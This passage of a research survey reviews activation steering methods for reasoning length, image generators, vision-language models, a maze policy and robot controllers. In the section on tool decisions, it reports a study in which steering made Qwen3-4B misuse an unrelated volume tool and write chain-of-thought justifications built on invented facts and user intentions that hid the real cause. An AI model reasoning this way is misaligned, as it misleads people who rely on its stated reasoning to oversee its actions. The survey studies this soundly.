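A stronger objection is that part of the gap may have little to do with reasoning. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model scored 69.5% and the 7-billion-parameter one 71.5%. The larger model probably isn't worse at arithmetic, so something else, such as the way it begins or presents an answer, may have lowered its score. In experiments by Sinii and colleagues, starting the answer with "To" alone raised another Qwen model's accuracy by 10 points. If the method fixed a problem of this kind, the gain would be counted as recovered reasoning.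 Comparing the method with a well-chosen opening phrase would show how much of the gain came from such fixes.

Other work supports the more modest claim that some models can reason at length without being trained as reasoning models. *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) steered a single feature at the first generated token, which made models write out their reasoning even when prompted not to. In Llama 3.3 70B, steering matched or beat prompting the model to reason step by step, and it produced much less text.

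### Shortening the chain of thought

Many steps in a chain of thought seem unnecessary. *First Try Matters* (2025) examined eight reasoning models on five mathematics benchmarks and found that what the models wrote after their first answer mostly confirmed that answer. Each extra token takes time and costs money, so several methods steer models away from checking their work.

*VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) builds such a vector by editing text. It uses a natural language autoencoder, a pair of models in which one explains an activation in words and the other reconstructs the activation from that explanation. The procedure, developed on Qwen3-1.7B, has five steps.

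1. In one solved competition problem, find the 35 paragraph breaks after which the model began to doubt its work, with a word such as "Wait" or "But".
2. Generate an explanation of the activation at each break. The explanation ends with a prediction of the text that comes next.
3. Replace that prediction with a fixed one, in which the derivation simply continues.
4. Reconstruct an activation from each version of the explanation, subtract the original from the edited one, and rescale the difference to length 1.
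5. Average the 35 differences and rescale the result to length 1.

While the model reasons, VERS adds this vector at every paragraph break after the first 256 tokens. The vector has the same norm as the activation, so adding it rotates the activation by 45 degrees when the two are perpendicular. Random vectors with the same norm made answers longer on average or left their length unchanged, so shortening the answers depends on the vector's direction.

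On the full GSM8K test, VERS saved 45.8% of tokens and lowered accuracy by 0.8 points. Prompting the model for a concise solution saved 34.9% and lowered accuracy by 0.1 points. On MATH-500, VERS saved 31.3% of tokens and lowered accuracy by 3.1 points, while the prompt saved 23.9% and lowered it by 1.8. On both benchmarks, the prompt saved about three quarters as many tokens as VERS, with a smaller loss of accuracy.

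The next table compares VERS with other methods on another 400 mathematics problems. Vitenko ran all the methods himself. SEAL is another steering vector, and DEER stops the reasoning once the model's confidence in a trial answer is high enough.

| Method | Tokens saved | Accuracy change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| VERS | 32.2% | −3.1 |
| VERS, half strength | 29.8% | −1.6 |
| SEAL | 18.6% | −1.8 |
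| Ban on words that open a doubt | 30.5% | −5.1 |
| DEER | 37.6% | −2.9 |

It isn't clear how much the explanations contribute. Vitenko didn't test whether hand-written sentences alone would produce a similar vector. The autoencoder captured only 30% of the variance in activations from chains of thought, compared with 63% for web and chat text. Subtracting the original vector reliably increased doubt, but a vector made from explanations edited to predict more doubt did not. So a developer can't assume that an edit will have the effect its words describe.

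### From 1.7 to 235 billion parameters

Vitenko used fitted linear maps, much as Bello and colleagues did, to transfer the vector to larger Qwen3 models, and tuned its strength for each model. The table shows results from a separate run on the same 400 problems, and results on 128 harder competition problems.

| Parameters | Tokens saved | Accuracy change (points) | Tokens saved, competition | Accuracy change, competition (points) |
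|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 30.2% | −2.1 | 14.1% | −7.0 |
| 8 billion | 31.9% | −0.1 | 11.1% | −3.2 |
| 30 billion | 30.2% | −0.6 | 11.6% | −5.4 |
| 235 billion | 35.1% | −0.8 | 22.5% | −5.6 |

Mean differences computed directly in the larger models saved 26.7% of tokens in the 8-billion-parameter model and 25.9% in the 30-billion one, less than the transferred vector saved. Random vectors sent through the same maps made the answers longer. The small accuracy losses on the 400 problems are only partly reassuring, because the larger models solved at least 97.8% of these problems without steering and may have needed little checking to do so. Every model lost accuracy on the competition problems.

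### Which checks does a model need?

Losses also grew with difficulty within MATH-500, from zero on the easiest problems to 8.2 points on the hardest, as expected if steering removed useful checks along with useless ones. In 1,000 chains of thought from the smallest model, only 1.8% of its doubts led it to correct a wrong answer, while 41% left a right answer unchanged and most of the rest left a wrong answer wrong.

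A probe predicted useful checks fairly well, scoring a paragraph break before a useful check above another break 84% of the time. But turning steering off where the probe predicted a useful check preserved no more accuracy than turning it off equally often at random, and it saved fewer tokens. Vectors built from useful and useless doubts had a cosine similarity of at least 0.98, so subtracting one kind of doubt also subtracts the other.

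Other papers report smaller losses in accuracy. *Reflection Steering* (2026) saved 21.8% of thinking tokens on MATH-500 with a loss of 0.1 points. *The Halt Vector* (2026) trained the effect of a stopping vector into the weights, which saved 25% with a loss of 2 points, though its sample was too small to measure that difference reliably. In *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026), suppressing backtracking made models slightly less likely to recover from a wrong answer but no more likely to abandon a right one, so overall accuracy barely changed.

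The best results on hard problems come from changing which parts of a model process each token, instead of adding a vector. *Routes of Reasoning* (2026) tested this on recent open models, including Qwen3.6, that send each token through a few of many small networks called experts. Changing the choice of experts cut token use by a median of 30.4% across 16 combinations of model and benchmark, and accuracy never fell by more than half a point. On AIME, a mathematics competition, accuracy rose by 2.1 to 3.3 points in three of the four models. The method also saved more tokens than a prompt for brevity in every case. VERS was tested on different models, so these results don't show that changing experts is better than adding vectors.

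### Does steering change the reasoning or its wording?

Counting doubt words misses much of what steering does. A vector might remove the word "Wait" without stopping the model from checking its work, or add the word without making the model doubt its answer. When Vitenko banned doubt words in one example, the model carried on checking in Chinese. In another test, VERS and a mean-difference vector both removed about 90% of the paragraphs that opened with doubt, but VERS shortened the median chain of thought by 55%, while the mean-difference vector shortened it by only 27%.

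Steering a model to reflect more doesn't guarantee better answers. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) steered an 8-billion-parameter model that can answer with or without a long chain of thought. The steering vector was the difference between the model's average activations in the two modes. At half strength, with long reasoning turned off, the steered model used about as many reflection words as a version trained by reinforcement learning, but it solved only 29% of AIME problems, while the trained version solved 43%. At full strength it solved 60%, up from 19% without steering, so the vector did more than add reflection words. About a quarter of the full-strength answers reached the 32,000-token limit.

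The clearest cases where the written steps change but the outcome doesn't come from decisions about using tools. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) computed the mean difference in activations between cases where a model went on to call a tool, such as a weather service, and cases where it didn't. They used activations from just before the reasoning began, when a probe could already predict the decision well. At the highest strengths, steering with this difference reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, benchmark and direction of steering. Steering with a vector from an unrelated true-or-false task reversed none.

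Steering Qwen3-4B away from calling tools often didn't change its decision but made its reasoning longer. On one benchmark, the chains of thought in these cases grew from an average of 208 tokens to 477. The additional text was mostly hesitation that led back to the same tool call.

When steering did change the decision, the written reasoning often gave a false justification. One user asked for the song "Baby Shark", but the only tool available controlled the volume. Without steering, Qwen3-4B explained that it couldn't play music. With steering, it noted that the request was about playing music, not adjusting the volume, but then treated the volume control as a way to play the song and set it to 100. Two judging models agreed on how to classify 58 of the cases where steering made Qwen3-4B call a tool on this benchmark. In 53 of those, they judged that Qwen3-4B had invented facts or user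 intentions to support the call. A person reading the chain of thought would not learn that steering had caused the decision.

Esakkiraja and colleagues take their results as evidence that models can decide before they reason. The probe supports this, but the steering experiment is weaker evidence because they added the vector throughout the prompt and the chain of thought, so it could have changed the decision at any point. Adding the vector only before the first word of reasoning would distinguish an early decision from one the model reached while writing.

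## Steering image generators, vision-language models and policies that act

Researchers added vectors to the codes inside image models before they tried the method on text. An autoencoder compresses a picture into a list of numbers, called a latent code, and its decoder turns the code back into a picture. In *Autoencoding beyond pixels using a learned similarity metric*, Larsen, Sønderby and colleagues (2015) trained an autoencoder on 202,599 photographs of faces. They used the dataset's labels, which they had not used in training, to average the codes of faces with an attribute and subtract the average for faces without it. Adding the difference to another face's code could give that person glasses, or a fringe that matched the colour and texture of their hair.

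This is a mean difference, so it may capture something correlated with the target, as the second premise describes. Larsen and colleagues noticed that being a man was correlated with having a moustache. White (2016) found a less obvious case in *Sampling Generative Networks*, where removing smiles from photographs also made the faces more masculine. The table shows the breakdown of the same dataset.

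| | Labelled male | Not labelled male |
|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 17% | 31% |
| Not smiling | 25% | 27% |

Men make up 35% of the smiling faces and 48% of the non-smiling ones. If smiling and gender contribute additively to the latent code, subtracting the smile vector therefore also shifts a face toward male, by about an eighth of the average difference between men and women. White duplicated images until the groups were balanced, and the side effect disappeared.

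Balancing needs a label for the correlated property, which isn't always available. People had tended to label dark pictures as blurry, so subtracting the blur vector made pictures brighter, and the dataset had no label for brightness. White instead blurred sharp pictures with a filter, so that each copy differed from its original only in blur, and subtracted the average code of the originals from that of the copies. It is much harder to change one property of a text without changing others.

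### Steering at each step of diffusion

A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes some of it at each step, running the same network on the previous step's result. A developer can add a vector at every step or only at some. Kwon, Jeong and Uh (2022), in *Diffusion Models Already Have a Semantic Latent Space*, added it at the bottleneck of a U-Net, a network that reduces the image to a coarse grid of activations and then enlarges it again. The bottleneck is the coarsest grid. *The Evolving Nature of Latent Spaces* (2025) points out that some information bypasses the bottleneck, so it doesn't describe the image completely.

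Steering has to overcome a cancellation in the way these models work. At step t the network estimates the noise ε in the current image xₜ, and the program computes the next image as

xₜ₋₁ = √aₜ₋₁ P + D

Here P = (xₜ − √(1 − aₜ) ε)/√aₜ is a prediction of the finished image, D = √(1 − aₜ₋₁) ε puts back the noise that should remain, and a is the share of the variance that comes from the image. Suppose a rises from 0.50 to 0.51 in one step, and steering raises ε by 1 at some pixel. Then √aₜ₋₁ P falls by 0.714 and D rises by 0.700, so the pixel changes by only 0.014.

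Kwon and colleagues use the steered estimate in P and the unsteered one in D, which keeps the full change of 0.714 but requires two runs of the network per step. *Learning Common and Salient Generative Factors Between Two Image Datasets* (2025) confirms that steering both terms barely changes the image. Yet *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (2023) obtained very similar edits with one run per step by rescaling the vector. Both findings can hold if the small changes left at each step add up and a longer vector enlarges them. The 2023 paper compared the two methods by looking at example images, so it doesn't show whether they cause equal damage.

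To find the vector, Kwon and colleagues trained a small network to output a shift for the bottleneck. The loss used CLIP, a model that measures how well images match text, to reward a change from "face" to "smiling face", and it penalised other changes to the picture. Training took about 20 minutes on three graphics processors. In a separate test, a shift optimised on one photograph also added smiles to images of other people, as the fourth premise requires. Scaling the shift gradually changed the strength of the smile, and negative scales worked even though training had never used them.

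Diffusion models determine an image's overall content in the early steps and its fine details later, so the method steers only the early steps. It stops steering when the predicted image is close enough to the original on LPIPS, a measure of how different two images look. During the last steps, it adds random noise to improve image quality.

Eighty people compared the results with those of DiffusionCLIP, which fine-tunes the whole model for each edit. The table shows how often they preferred steering.

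| Edits | Image quality | Natural change | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, familiar attributes such as smiling | 98% | 88% | 95% |
| Faces, unfamiliar styles such as Pixar | 72% | 60% | 63% |
| Churches | 73% | 72% | 77% |

The advantage shrinks for styles that weren't in the face model's training data. Some of the advantage in quality may come from the noise in the last steps rather than the vector.

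A vector could still need to change from step to step as the noise decreases. *Through Van Gogh's Eyes* (2026) found that bottleneck activations for different artists' styles formed separate clusters at all four noise levels it examined. This makes a reusable style direction plausible but doesn't prove that steering along it will work.

### Steering one region of an image

Many newer image generators are transformers with a residual stream, where each position represents a patch of the image. *SHIFT* (2026) uses mean activation differences between paired prompts to remove concepts from images made by Flux, one such model. Adding the steering vector after a whole transformer block suppressed the target concepts at least as well as adding it at another point within the block, and it harmed other concepts less.

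*D-Scope* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) steers with a single SAE feature. Most features have no label, so the method uses a written request to find the feature in four steps.

1. For each feature, collect the 64 image patches on which it is most active, each from a different image.
2. Convert the patches to vectors with SigLIP 2, a model that represents images and text in the same space, and average them.
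3. Convert the request, such as "red dress", to a vector in the same space. Subtract the vector for "dress", so that the search favours redness over clothing.
4. Choose the feature whose average is most similar to the result.

Inside the region that should change, the program then applies

h′ = h + ρR(t)d̂

where d̂ is the feature's direction with length 1, R(t) is the typical activation length at step t, and ρ is the relative strength. It leaves activations outside the region alone, but attention can still carry the change there.

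Xu and colleagues tested 100 changes, each in ten contexts. They measured concept change as the increase in how well the region matched the request, as scored by SigLIP 2, and used LPIPS to measure how much the rest of the image changed. Subtracting the general word improved the average match in every configuration but didn't consistently protect the rest of the image. In one example, doubling ρ from 0.15 to 0.30 had no effect on the dress but nearly doubled the change outside it.

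Steering with one feature achieved up to 86% of the gain from steering with a vector computed using the activations of an actual target image. This figure overstates the method's performance, because Xu and colleagues chose the best strength separately for each case. SigLIP 2 also selects the feature and scores the result, so any mistaken association in that model could count as success. Human ratings or scores from an unrelated model would be a better check.

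Comparing methods at the same level of distortion avoids the problem of choosing steering strengths. *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (2026) did this on 296 pairs of images, using directions that changed during denoising. No SAE design was clearly better than the others at equal distortion. Better reconstruction doesn't guarantee better control, since Xu and colleagues found SAEs that reconstructed activations accurately but left much of their dictionary unused.

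### Where an image enters a language model

Most vision-language models take images as input and write text. An image encoder turns each patch of the image into a vector, and a small network converts that vector to the width of the language model's residual stream. The patches occupy positions in the sequence alongside the words, and the same layers process both. A steering vector added at every position changes how the model represents both the image and the text, so a developer who wants to change only the wording should steer only the text positions.

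Researchers often steer vision-language models to stop them from describing objects that aren't in the picture. The share of mentioned objects that are absent is a poor measure on its own, because it can fall when the model mentions fewer objects. Suppose a description names ten objects, two of them absent. If the steered model names only five, all present, its hallucination rate falls from 20% to zero, but it also omits three of the eight real objects it named before. ITI's truthfulness scores had the same problem, because evasive answers counted as truthful.

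Some of what researchers learn from text models may carry over to other kinds of models. For example, *The Truth Stays in the Family* reused Vicuna's ranking of attention heads in LLaVA-1.5. A ranking can transfer even when a steering vector doesn't, because a head can keep its role while its activations change direction.

### The cheese vector

A policy is a network that chooses actions. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies a policy with 3.5 million parameters that moves through mazes to reach a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always near the top-right corner. When the cheese is elsewhere, the policy sometimes finds it and sometimes heads for the corner instead.

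For each maze, the researchers recorded the activations at a middle layer with the agent at its starting square, then removed the cheese and recorded them again. The difference is the cheese vector. They tested it on 100 mazes at the square where the paths to the cheese and the corner separate. Subtracting the vector made the agent much less likely to turn towards the cheese, while adding it had no effect.

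The arithmetic suggests why. Let c be the activation with cheese and n the activation without it. At the starting square, subtracting the vector gives c − (c − n) = n, so the rest of the network behaves as if there were no cheese. On other squares the match is only approximate, because the vector was computed at the starting square. Adding the vector gives 2c − n, which need not match any real maze. Subtraction therefore satisfies the third premise almost by construction, so its success is little evidence of how later layers handle unfamiliar activations.

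A second vector came from changing the maze so that its top-right corner reached higher. Adding this vector drew the agent to the corner, but subtracting it didn't drive the agent away. Adding the corner vector while subtracting the cheese vector produced both effects.

These are tied to places, unlike most language-model vectors. The layer has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid that corresponds to the maze, and 11 channels track the cheese. Replacing the values in those 11 with values from a maze whose cheese was elsewhere changed the agent's most likely move in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the other maze had its cheese in the same place. Setting just one of the layer's 32,768 activations to 5.5 often sent the agent to the corresponding part of the maze. Moving the cheese itself was more effective, so the network must also track it in ways the researchers didn't find.

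### Robots that follow instructions

Vision-language-action models control robots. Developers usually make them by training a vision-language model on recorded robot movements, with rarely used tokens representing actions. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) asked whether concepts learned from text still affect a model that outputs only actions.

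An MLP's output is a sum of fixed vectors, one per neuron, weighted by how active each neuron is. Häon and colleagues compared these vectors with the model's vocabulary and grouped neurons whose vectors corresponded to words such as "slow" or "up". During a task, they held the activity of a chosen group at a constant value, much like clamping SAE features. This method needs no extra training data, which is scarce in robotics. One limitation is that a single neuron may respond to several concepts.

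In simulation, the researchers steered OpenVLA, a model with 7 billion parameters, through ten long tasks such as putting objects away. Steering the "fast" neurons produced on average 28% more movement of the robot's hand than steering the "slow" ones. Without a comparison with unsteered runs, we can't tell whether the "fast" neurons sped the robot up or the "slow" ones slowed it down. Steering the "up" neurons had an average effect of 0.098 in all layers together, 0.086 in late layers and only 0.007 in early ones. Results varied so much between runs that the gap between early and late layers was only 0.38 standard deviations.

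The hardware tests used a UR5 robot arm and π₀-FAST, a model with 3 billion parameters. The researchers first fine-tuned the model on demonstrations that varied in height or speed, with instructions that didn't mention the variation. In one task the arm put a toy penguin in a basket, and in the other it put a toy seal on a plate. Each condition had ten runs.

| Neurons | Result |
|---|---|
| "Low" | Lowest paths |
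| "High" | Similar to no steering |
| "Slow" | Smallest planned movements |
| "Fast" | Similar to no steering |
| Random | Little effect |

Adding the same words to the prompt had less effect than steering. Häon and colleagues suggest that "high" and "fast" failed because the model already represented its normal movements as high and fast. The control with random neurons makes it unlikely that just any disturbance would lower the arm.

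The speed result is weaker than it looks because the robot never carried out the steered actions in that test. The researchers calculated those actions but had the robot carry out only the unsteered ones, so that they could compare all conditions on the same camera images. Only the height test shows a physical robot behaving differently under steering.

Later studies suggest where robot steering could go wrong. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) detected from a model's activations, with over 99% accuracy, whether the model had connected its instructions with the scene. It concludes that failures arise later, when the model turns this information into actions. If so, strengthening the instruction's representation might do little. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) cites a study of five models in which averaging activations over token positions, as many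 language-model methods do, destroyed information needed for the actions. The usual test, reconstruction quality, did not reveal this loss.

### Time steps, continuous outputs and physical success

Steering early and then stopping can work in both diffusion and language models. Kwon and colleagues edit only the early steps of image generation, and Zhu and Zhu often kept much of the effect by steering only the first few tokens of an answer. In both cases, the later steps build on what steering has already changed. But a diffusion model revises the whole image at every step, while a language model can't revise a token it has already written. A robot's actions also change what its camera records next, so the effect of a small steering change can grow or fade in ways that a test on recorded images would miss.

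Häon and colleagues could find directions by comparing neurons with a vocabulary because OpenVLA and π₀-FAST output tokens. Other models have a separate module for actions, and if it outputs continuous numbers, there is no vocabulary to compare with. A developer could still find a direction by taking the mean difference between, say, high and low movements, as Larsen and colleagues used mean differences for faces.

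The effects of steering are easier to measure in robots, because a researcher can record height in centimetres without asking a language model to judge it. But measuring speed alone can mislead, since a robot that has stopped moving would get the best possible score for slowness. Häon and colleagues warn that one group of "slow" neurons can mix "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck". Reporting how many tasks the steered robot completes, and how often it drops or hits something, would show whether it is being careful or is stuck.
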